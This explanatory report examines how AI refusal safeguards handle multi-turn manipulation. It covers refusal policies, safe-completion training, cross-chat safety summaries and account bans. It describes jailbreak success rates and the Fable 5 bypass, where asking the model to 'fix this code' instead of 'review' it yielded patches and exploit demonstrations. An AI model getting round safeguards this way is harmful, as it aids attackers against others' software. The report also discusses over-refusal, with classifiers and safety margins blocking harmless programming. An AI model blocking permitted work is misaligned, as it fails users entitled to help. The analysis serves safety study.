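h = P(unsafe) − P(most likely safe rating)

The system blocks a message if h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin that the operator chooses. Suppose the network gives the unsafe rating a probability of 40% and the most likely safe rating 45%. Then h is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, and the message passes if η is 0. If η is 0.1, the sum is 0.05 and the system blocks the message.

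The more ambitious requirement is that a state counts as safe only if no plausible next message could push h + η to zero or above. The system should therefore react before the conversation is one question away from that threshold. Nobody can list every plausible next message, so in training Hu, Robey and Liu assume that the recorded attack messages are the worst ones possible. The mathematical guarantee depends on that assumption.

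The later test by Miah and colleagues suggests that this defence often fails, with an average attack success rate of 50.6%. Two of the seven attack programs succeeded only 7.5% of the time, but three others succeeded between 74.2% and 87.4% of the time. The filter evidently detects some styles of attack far better than others. Harmless prompts got a full answer 87.5% of the time, more often than with the reminders.

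Miah and colleagues' own system, TRACE, has the assistant write an assessment before every reply. The assistant looks for 11 signs of manipulation, including emotional pressure, claimed authority and attempts to exploit earlier replies. It then makes the best case that the user is honest and the best case that the user is attacking, and scores each from 1 to 10. An overall risk score from 1 to 5 determines the reply. The assistant answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3 and refuses at 4 or 5. This resembles the new-facts check because the assistant has to consider an innocent explanation before it refuses.

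After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on such assessments, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, and the model fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts, about the same as without a defence. The two attack programs left out of the training succeeded about 20% of the time. The training also worked on a second small model. The defence adds about 250 tokens of reasoning per turn in harmless conversations and about 520 in attacks.

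These are the best results of any method here, though they come from the team that designed it. Like Ma and colleagues, the team tested over-refusal only on single prompts, not conversations. The assessment also happens inside the model the user is trying to persuade, and Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew its format could try to manipulate it.

Memory of earlier refusals is harder to evaluate. In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study attackers who reword a request after each refusal. They argue that blocking each attempt separately gives attackers hints and misses the overall pattern, so their system keeps a record of the conversation across turns. They report attack success rates 69% lower on average than with competing defences. But their system also delays its replies and sends suspected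 attackers decoy answers, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of remembering refusals. The new-facts check and the transcript check therefore remain reasoned proposals without published trials of their own.

### When consistency is the wrong goal

An assistant that values consistency for its own sake is easy to exploit. At turn five of the refund conversation, paying the refund is the reply most consistent with the assistant's earlier concession and apology. The checks must therefore be one-sided, so that an earlier refusal can count against granting a request but an earlier concession can't count in favour of it. The assistant should compare its replies with the rule and give its latest reply no special authority.

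Asking the assistant whether it is sure won't correct a mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that unsupported challenges made models abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong ones. The study used factual questions, but its findings are a reason to give the assistant the rule or the relevant passage instead of only asking it to reconsider. Honest users also need a way to reach a person, because a check that keeps returning to the first refusal will preserve it even if it was a mistake.

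Sometimes the transcript check will find that the assistant did promise the refund. The promise broke the shop's rule, but the customer may have relied on it, for instance by throwing away the box. The shop's staff should decide whether to honour it, and the assistant shouldn't settle the question by pretending that the promise doesn't exist.

Leaving out the history also lets every part of a task split across turns pass the fresh-request check, so the check can't replace a monitor that adds up risk over the whole conversation.

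The opposite problem is rejecting a good reason because it comes late. Suppose the customer mentions at turn four that the kettle is a replacement for a faulty one and arrived ten days ago. People often leave out the decisive detail until someone refuses them, and a rigid check would reject it as another excuse. The new-facts check handles this case because the shop can confirm the delivery date. Teams should test for it. *FIGS* describes an earlier benchmark, SycoBench-600, that measures both whether models give in and whether they accept corrections selectively, although most of its items are single messages.

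Much of what people tell an assistant can't be confirmed. A nurse who explains her job before asking about a dangerous dose has no order record to support her claim, so the fresh-request check would ignore her job. That does little harm if the operator would refuse the request from anyone. But for most medical or legal questions, the assistant needs to know the user's circumstances to give a good answer, and a check that ignores them would make the answer worse for nearly everyone.

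## Can a refusal policy disregard the framing of a request?

A nurse who explains her job before asking about a dangerous dose gives the assistant an unverifiable reason to answer. A consistency check can remove that reason, but the refusal policy, the written rules on what an assistant declines, should first specify whether it counts. If the policy gave framing no weight, a manipulative user would have far fewer ways to influence the assistant, because flattery, invented roles and sad stories don't change what the answer would let someone do.

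The shop's refund rule already disregards how a request is framed, because it depends only on the purchase date and the order record. Rules about information are harder to write, since nobody knows what a stranger will do with an explanation.

### Three ways to judge a request

A policy can judge the intent that the user states, or it can judge what the answer would enable. It can also judge both, while giving no weight to favourable claims that nobody can check. Suppose three people ask how burglar alarms fail:

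| What the person adds | Judging the stated intent | Judging what the answer would enable | Judging both, without trusting excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full answer | General weaknesses, but no steps for defeating a particular alarm | General weaknesses only |
| "I install alarms for a living" | Full answer | General weaknesses only | General weaknesses only |
| "I'm planning a burglary" | Refusal | General weaknesses only | Refusal |

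Judging the stated intent gives the most help to real installers, but also to anyone who can imitate one. The attacker writes the evidence the assistant relies on and can revise it over several turns until the assistant accepts it. Judging the answer instead removes that opportunity, but real installers then get the same limited explanation as everyone else.

A policy that judges both the request and its framing gives admissions of bad intent more weight than excuses, although the assistant can verify neither. This makes sense because few people falsely say they are planning a burglary, and believing someone who does leads only to an unnecessary refusal. Believing a false excuse can do much more harm. Crime novelists and people making dark jokes will sometimes be refused unfairly.

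An assistant should give little weight to an excuse, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one person in 1,000 who asks a certain question means harm, and 20% of the honest askers mention a relevant job. If 20% of the attackers also mention one, the risk among those who do is still one in 1,000. But once attackers learn that the claim works, they will all make it. Out of a million askers, 199,800 honest people and 1,000 attackers will then claim the job, so the risk among them rises to about one in 200. The claim is now a mild warning sign, even though nearly everyone who makes it is honest.

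A refusal policy that judges the answer can ignore the user's stated reasons for wanting the information, but it still has to consider what the user has already received, as TurnGate does. Otherwise, it would miss a task split into harmless-looking parts.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, mostly bases refusals on both the content of a request and its framing. In the version of 27 October 2025, the assistant should refuse to help a user who reveals an illegal purpose, "even if it would have provided the same information in a different context". If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and help.

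In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a sphere. The assistant should calculate it if the user merely calls the sphere a bomb, but not if they say they want to build the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy. In the second case, it shouldn't give the formula even with a disclaimer about the bomb. The formula is in school textbooks, so the refusal withholds nothing dangerous. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

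A good purpose affects the decision to refuse much less than a bad one does. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for restricted and sensitive content, and says even seemingly legitimate research doesn't justify supplying new forbidden material. It also tells the assistant never to decide whether to refuse by asking about a user's intent. This is probably wise, since an attacker can answer such a question as easily as anyone and can learn from it which answer would work.

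Two other provisions apply to long conversations. Under the first, text with less authority, including the assistant's own earlier messages, should not influence how the assistant interprets rules with more authority. In the refund conversation, neither the customer's appeal to fairness nor the assistant's apology should change how the assistant interprets the shop's rule. Under the second, the assistant may translate, summarise or correct the grammar of forbidden text that the user has pasted in, because the user already has it. It may not fill in missing parts, such as the other half of a recipe, or correct dangerous instructions.

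Framing still matters for some content. OpenAI, for example, permits extreme gore in scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts. A scientific context usually changes the text, because a surgical manual describes an injury differently from a passage written to shock. An artistic context is easier to abuse, since a user can put a passage in a story without changing the passage.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document, so these rules describe its aims better than they describe how its products behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the kettle customer's claim about a promised refund. The notes list no change to the rules on stated intent.

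Refusing based on stated intent also leaves a gap, which OpenAI conceded when it published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, the ideal assistant refuses to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but may tell a shopkeeper how to deter shoplifters, and a thief can learn from the same advice.

### Training a model to judge its own answer

Writing an output-based policy does not ensure that a model will follow it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's earlier model o3 for the same electrical details for remotely igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter.

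Yuan and colleagues blame o3's training. OpenAI had taught the model to sort prompts into ones to answer and ones to refuse, which emphasises when to refuse over what makes an answer unsafe. A model trained that way has to infer the user's intent from wording that the user controls.

An alternative, safe completion, gives the safe part of an answer and withholds the unsafe part. When GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, received a request that read like an exercise, it withheld the electrical figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

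The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI attaches the relevant safety policy to each example prompt and has a reasoning model consult it before answering. The model chooses between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the prompts, reasoning and answers without the attached policy, so it has to learn to apply the policy from memory.

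The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies and earns a reward for each one:

r = h × s

Here h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, a borderline one something in between, and a fully compliant reply 1. A reply can earn its helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. With invented scores, five replies to a dual-use question might compare as follows:

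| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with good alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them, the unexplained refusal would get a reward of 1.1, barely more than the 1.0 for the dangerous instructions. Multiplying them reduces the reward for the dangerous instructions to zero, however helpful they are.

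The formula doesn't completely rule out violations, though. The explanation with a borderline detail earns slightly more than the entirely safe one, because the gain in helpfulness outweighs the loss in safety. How often a real model would learn to include such details depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline replies.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal behaviour. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but it now depends on whether the reply would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. The assistant may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but no targeted or highly actionable help.

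Framing can still influence the assistant in two ways. The models that grade safety and helpfulness are given the prompt as well as the reply, so a misleading prompt could also skew their grades. And if the user clearly intends harm, the assistant must still refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. Safe completion changes how the assistant treats unclear requests much more than how it treats requests that reveal harmful intent.

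### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair had the same architecture and the same training apart from the safety method, so any difference between their results should come from that method. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model wrote four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model graded the replies and classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious.

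In the controlled pair, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on malicious prompts about the same. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but these differences can't be attributed entirely to the safety method.

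In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The grader scored only safe replies for helpfulness, giving 1 point for a bare refusal, 2 for safety education and 3 for a suitable alternative. A model can therefore gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively.

Human reviewers largely agreed with the automatic grader. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, with three to five reviewers per comparison, and didn't receive OpenAI's policy:

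| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. In the controlled pair, safe completion also cut by a third the share of replies that reviewers called clearly unsafe. GPT-5 Thinking had half as many such replies as o3. Helpfulness improved much more than safety, and reviewers still considered about one reply in ten unsafe.

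On 620 prompts about biological risks, the controlled models were equally safe, and safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point. Among the production models, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model that routinely withholds detail evidently does less harm when it misclassifies a request.

These experiments graded separate replies to each prompt, so they don't measure what a user could obtain by continuing to ask. A partial answer could give an attacker the vocabulary for the next question. In Cisco's later tests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed far more often in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts. If OpenAI trained those models in the same way, safe completion alone doesn't make a model resist a persistent attacker.

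*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative version that does not change when the model refuses, but only adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. In principle, this gives a persistent user less forbidden material to build on than a partial answer does, but it also gives an honest user less of what they asked for.

### How "fix this code" got past Fable 5

Safe completion works when the assistant can separate the useful part of an answer from the dangerous part. A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 involved a case where it couldn't.

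Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get security findings out of Fable 5.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gathered open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they told it to "review the code for security issues" but produced patches when they told it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing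 those patches.

The bypass needed no flattery, invented role or story. The two requests stated different purposes but involved the same work, since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the process to find flaws in someone else's software.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts that test patches, but the two accounts could describe the same code. To prove that a patch works, a programmer often runs the attack against the old version, where it succeeds, and the new one, where it fails, so the test is also a working demonstration of the attack.

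The White House learned of the finding partly through a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the US and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

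### Four categories of use and a safety margin

After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
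| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The categories depend mainly on how much an answer helps attackers compared with defenders. Prohibited uses help attackers far more. Anthropic says that whether a high-risk dual use is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Fable 5 can't confirm either from a conversation, so Anthropic blocks these requests whatever the user says about their job. This resembles the policy of judging the answer and ignoring excuses.

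A request to fix code could fall into any of three categories in this scheme, and nobody can tell which until the model has examined the code. Repairing a known flaw is benign, finding a simple flaw is low-risk dual use, and finding one that other models miss is high-risk. A filter that classifies requests by their wording will therefore block some benign requests and allow some high-risk ones. An exchange classifier does better because it can also examine the reply, but it then has to estimate how difficult the flaw was to find.

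Anthropic deals with this uncertainty partly through its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier deliberately blocks. Suppose a classifier gives each of 10,000 cybersecurity requests a risk score from 0 to 100, and 100 of the requests are harmful. Blocking everything above 70 might stop 80 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. Lowering the limit to 40 might stop 98 harmful requests and 600 harmless ones. In this invented example, the lower limit blocks about 31 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

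The margin also reduces some of the effect of framing. If a clever story lowers the score of a harmful request from 75 to 55, the request gets past a limit of 70 but not a limit of 40. Anthropic regards the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor because they reached only into the model's enlarged margin or slightly beyond it, not the clearly harmful uses.

### What the tighter block achieved

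In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In most of the rest, the user presumably gets some security information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no success rate for other wordings, which matters because the original bypass was also a rewording.

But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. Without that number, it is hard to judge the classifier by the 99% figure, because a filter that blocked every request mentioning code would score even higher.

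When Anthropic blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. But Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report and produce the same demonstration of an attack. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 could also produce the demonstration. For these flaws, the block probably has less effect on what the user learns than on which model answers. It matters more for difficult flaws that only Fable 5 could find, and according to Anthropic, the report contained no evidence that the technique worked on those.

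Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, consider both extraordinarily strong. The Amazon researchers still got past the old ones with an everyday request. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, but people looking for elaborate jailbreaks can easily overlook what an ordinary programmer would type.

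Anthropic can reduce the margin again as its classifiers improve. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that make the company's biology classifier flag many fewer harmless requests than at launch. But a better classifier can help only when the honest user and the attacker need different answers that it can learn to distinguish.

### Security risk or ordinary programming?

Moussouris argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". She considers helping defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs to be the most valuable work an AI model can do for security. A model that can't respond to requests to fix code is worse at protecting software. Attackers can also use open-weight and foreign models, which she expects to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

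She compares the controls to earlier ones that backfired. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. A 2013 international agreement on "intrusion software" threatened to delay the sharing of information about new flaws because its language was so broad. Moussouris has relevant experience because she helped renegotiate that agreement, though her company also earns its money by helping organisations handle software flaws.

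Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals shared her view and signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that Fable 5's protections were already so aggressive that people in the field joked about them.

Anthropic agreed with much of this but still tightened the block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* calls the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and says that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what weaker models offer would rank lowest on Anthropic's own severity scale. The new classifier may therefore have done more to restore the government's confidence than to reduce danger, although Anthropic doesn't describe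 it that way.

The government's side is harder to assess because the public knows its reasoning mainly from other people's accounts. Anthropic says that the order cited national security without giving details, and that officials had described the evidence to it only verbally. Kahn relates that Axios cited an unnamed source who suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer had worsened tensions with the administration. This is weak evidence about motives, but it makes it harder to treat the order as a purely technical judgement.

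Officials still had a reasonable case for caution. Understanding AI notes that without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking capabilities as Mythos. If a trivial rewording could get past those safeguards for simple flaws, it might also have worked for serious ones. Anthropic's later tests suggest that it didn't, but the government acted three days after the launch, before those tests were complete. This justifies an urgent investigation more clearly than it justifies withdrawing both models from everyone.

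Moussouris's prediction was fairly accurate. The specific technique could be blocked, but not without interfering with honest programming. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that defenders code and debug every day, so sending those tasks to a weaker model leaves the organisations that most need help more exposed. She doesn't measure how much this slows defenders down. Since Opus 4.8 can handle simple flaws, the loss should be greatest on difficult ones.

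### When the honest and harmful answers are identical

Suppose a maintainer and an attacker each submit the same open-source program and ask for its flaws to be fixed. The maintainer wants to install the patch, while the attacker wants to see what it repairs in order to break into computers that haven't installed it yet. The useful answer is the same for both, so a policy that disregards framing must either answer both or refuse both. A better classifier won't change that, because the answers contain no difference to detect.

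The developer then has to choose for the whole group of people who might want that answer. Let p be the share who would misuse it, b its average value to an honest user, and c the average additional harm a misuser could do with it. Answering is better than refusing if:

(1 − p) × b > p × c

If one person in 1,000 would misuse the answer, the developer should provide it as long as the harm per misuser is less than 999 times the benefit per honest user. For a simple flaw that every model can find, the additional harm is close to zero, so the assistant should answer. For weapon instructions that could kill thousands of people, it should refuse, even if most people asking are students. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula helps explain the Fable 5 dispute, in which Moussouris and Anthropic thought the additional harm was tiny and the government apparently feared it wasn't.

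A safe completion can sometimes avoid the choice between complying and refusing by giving a third answer that has most of the benefit and little of the harm. For example, general advice on burglar alarms may satisfy a curious homeowner without helping a burglar. This doesn't work for a maintainer who has to fix a flaw in a program, because general advice on secure programming won't fix it and the specific patch reveals the flaw.

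The other option is to obtain evidence that the user can't make up. Anthropic does this by reserving Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two access tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A verified role can justify a fuller answer because it lowers the likely share of misusers. A claimed role has this effect only until attackers start making the same claim. Moussouris objects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so the policy for unverified users will still determine what help most defenders get.

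## Should safeguards carry information from one conversation to the next?

A user whom the assistant has refused can open a new chat, where the model starts with an empty transcript. Monitors and consistency checks normally cover a single conversation, so they miss warning signs from the earlier one.

Suppose the shop's assistant has refused the kettle refund, and the customer has learned that a manager's approval has to be on record. The customer opens a new chat and tries a different story, and the assistant has no trace of the first attempt. A user can also split up a forbidden task more easily by asking for each part in a separate chat.

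The shop can easily fix this by saving a note with the order, recording that it refused a refund at 45 days and found no record of the approval the customer mentioned. The note would appear in every later chat about that order, even if the customer came back under another name, and it wouldn't affect their other purchases. An assistant that answers general questions has no order to attach a note to, so the note has to go with the person's account, where a mistake can do more damage.

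### How OpenAI's safety summaries work

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them later only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

For example, a user might write that they want to hurt a former colleague, then ask in a new chat two days later how to find someone's address. People ask the second question for many good reasons, such as sending a wedding invitation. A note about the first chat would give ChatGPT reason to be careful. OpenAI trained it to respond to such context by calming the situation, withholding harmful details or suggesting something safer.

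The notes should contain only facts that matter for safety, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, though it doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and how long the model should take it into account.

Personal memory has a different purpose from safety summaries. Willison (2024) describes the original version in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. ChatGPT saved facts about the user and received them at the start of every later conversation, and users could read the list and delete any item. OpenAI's post on safety summaries mentions no such control. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* tells ChatGPT users that they are in control of their data, but that seems to describe personal memory better than safety summaries.

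If users could freely delete these notes, an attacker would start by deleting them. But an honest user can't correct a note without knowing that it exists. A company could tell users when a note is affecting the answers they get and let them dispute it, without letting them erase it on demand. This would reveal to attackers some of what the system had detected, so it would suit notes about distress better than notes about attempts to get past a safeguard.

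### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. It reports these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row can reflect safety summaries, because a single conversation has no earlier chat to summarise. But OpenAI had also trained the model to use earlier context more carefully, and the results don't separate the effect of that training from that of the summaries.

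OpenAI also doesn't give the rates before the update or say whether the gains are relative. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which is half as many safe responses again, or from 40% to 90%, which is 50 percentage points. Some of the missing information follows from the fact that no rate can exceed 100%. If the gain is relative, the earlier rate b must satisfy:

1.5 × b ≤ 1

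The earlier version therefore failed at least about a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm if the gain is relative, and at least half if it is in percentage points. The 52% gain across conversations implies much the same about harm to others. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so ordinary users would have met such failures less often, but the earlier version clearly performed poorly.

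The company also checked the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI concludes that the notes were generally accurate, but an average can hide serious errors. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, a factuality average of about 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest 5, so most had a small flaw. It could also mean that about one note in six scored 1 and the rest 5, in which case a substantial minority of users would have a badly false note.

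In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. This is reassuring for the great majority of conversations, but it is little evidence about the users most likely to be harmed by a mistake, who have an inaccurate note on their account and ask a legitimate question about a sensitive subject.

OpenAI ran all of these tests internally and doesn't say how many conversations the main results are based on. The results are evidence that context from earlier chats can help, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how much.

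### Would the notes help against manipulation?

OpenAI built safety summaries for suicide, self-harm and violence against others. It says only that it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Using safety summaries against multi-turn social engineering is therefore an extrapolation.

There is a reasonable case for carrying information between conversations. A user who rewords a refused request in a new chat relies on the same gap as in the example of the former colleague, where the later request looks ordinary without the earlier one. A note of past refusals would also make repeated attempts less useful, because small chances of success add up only if the attacker can keep trying. An assistant that knows it has refused three requests can treat the fourth more carefully, and the operator can stop the attempts altogether.

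But an attacker, unlike most people in distress, would try to get around the notes. Someone who knew about them could keep each chat bland or use a different account for each part of a task. They could also try to influence what the notes contain. If a user claims in several chats to be a toxicologist, a careless summary might include the claim as fact, and the assistant would start the next conversation believing it.

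Notes meant to guard against manipulation should therefore only make the assistant more cautious. They should also separate what happened from what the user claimed. "Refused a request for dosing details; user then gave two different jobs" is a useful note because a later model or a human reviewer can compare it with the conversation. "User is manipulative" is much worse because it is a verdict without evidence and could affect how the assistant handles unrelated questions. OpenAI's emphasis on short, factual notes fits this approach, but the company has published no test in which a user tried to plant a false note.

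OpenAI has since extended its use of earlier chats, but again for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a 30 October announcement that if recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused. OpenAI is working on applying the same stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even without such signs. It planned to begin introducing the changes over the following weeks. OpenAI doesn't define what counts as a warning sign.

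### From a flag to a ban

A safety summary changes how the assistant answers. The company can also act against the account, and it has more information for that decision than the assistant has in any one chat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, sets out the process:

1. Automated systems search users' content and behaviour for possible violations. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known harmful files.
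2. Trained staff assess what the systems flag. They can read the surrounding conversation and consider patterns over time.
3. The reviewers dismiss the case, send it for closer review or decide that the user has broken the rules.
4. For a serious enough violation, OpenAI revokes access. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones.
5. The user can appeal.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit attempts to get round its safeguards, so a persistent manipulator could in principle lose their account even if every attempt failed. Human review matters because researchers, novelists and curious people can trigger the same pattern of refusals. But the April post concentrates on violence and doesn't say how often OpenAI bans anyone for manipulation alone.

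Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for revealing so little about how its detection system works. The May post added the results on safety summaries. But neither post gives error rates for the automated flags or the human decisions, so an outsider can't tell how many honest users the process affects.

Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to introduce a penalty lighter than a ban. It may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT has ended several of that account's chats because the user seemed fixated on violence. A mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken ban, and a pause still slows an attacker down.

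### When the company calls the police

OpenAI notifies the police when it judges that a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. Some cases first get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI can notify the police even if the user hasn't stated a target, a method and a time, since someone planning violence may never type all three into ChatGPT.

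OpenAI used to make only about 15 to 30 such referrals a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. At a meeting in summer 2025, staff who investigated dangerous users pushed for many more. OpenAI's lawyers argued for more privacy, and the company warned that police arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family.

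In two of the cases in that report, OpenAI's staff had read far more than one message and still disagreed about what to do. A teenager in Texas used ChatGPT to role-play shootings at his school in detail. OpenAI didn't contact the police, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since. Another user described gun violence over several days, and some employees wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. In February 2026, that user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company says it would refer that account today.

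OpenAI now says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, at least 25 times the old rate. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gives no breakdown by outcome, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase reflects better detection, a lower threshold or more dangerous conversations. OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027, and Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that updates will follow every six months.

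OpenAI has handled self-harm differently. TechIssuesToday reports that the company earlier said it was not referring such cases to the police, because these conversations are uniquely private. In May 2026 it introduced an alternative that the user controls. According to its Japanese announcement, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), an adult can name one trusted person, whom OpenAI may notify if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Such alerts can fail, however, and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

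Calling the police would be excessive for ordinary manipulation, such as talking a shop into a refund. The parts of this process that still apply are recording repeated attempts, having a person review the whole pattern, and giving users the right to appeal.

### Looking for patterns without reading the text

Businesses that build products on these models often don't want the model's developer to keep their customers' conversations. OpenAI offers some of them zero data retention, which means it doesn't store prompts or replies after processing a request. The older safety checks for these businesses examined each interaction separately, so they could miss an attack spread over many interactions.

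OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents Private Safety Processing as a possible solution. Conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under an encryption key only the customer has. Automated systems look for misuse across related interactions, including repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts and threats disguised as routine research. If they find something, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but doesn't receive the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation in an appeal.

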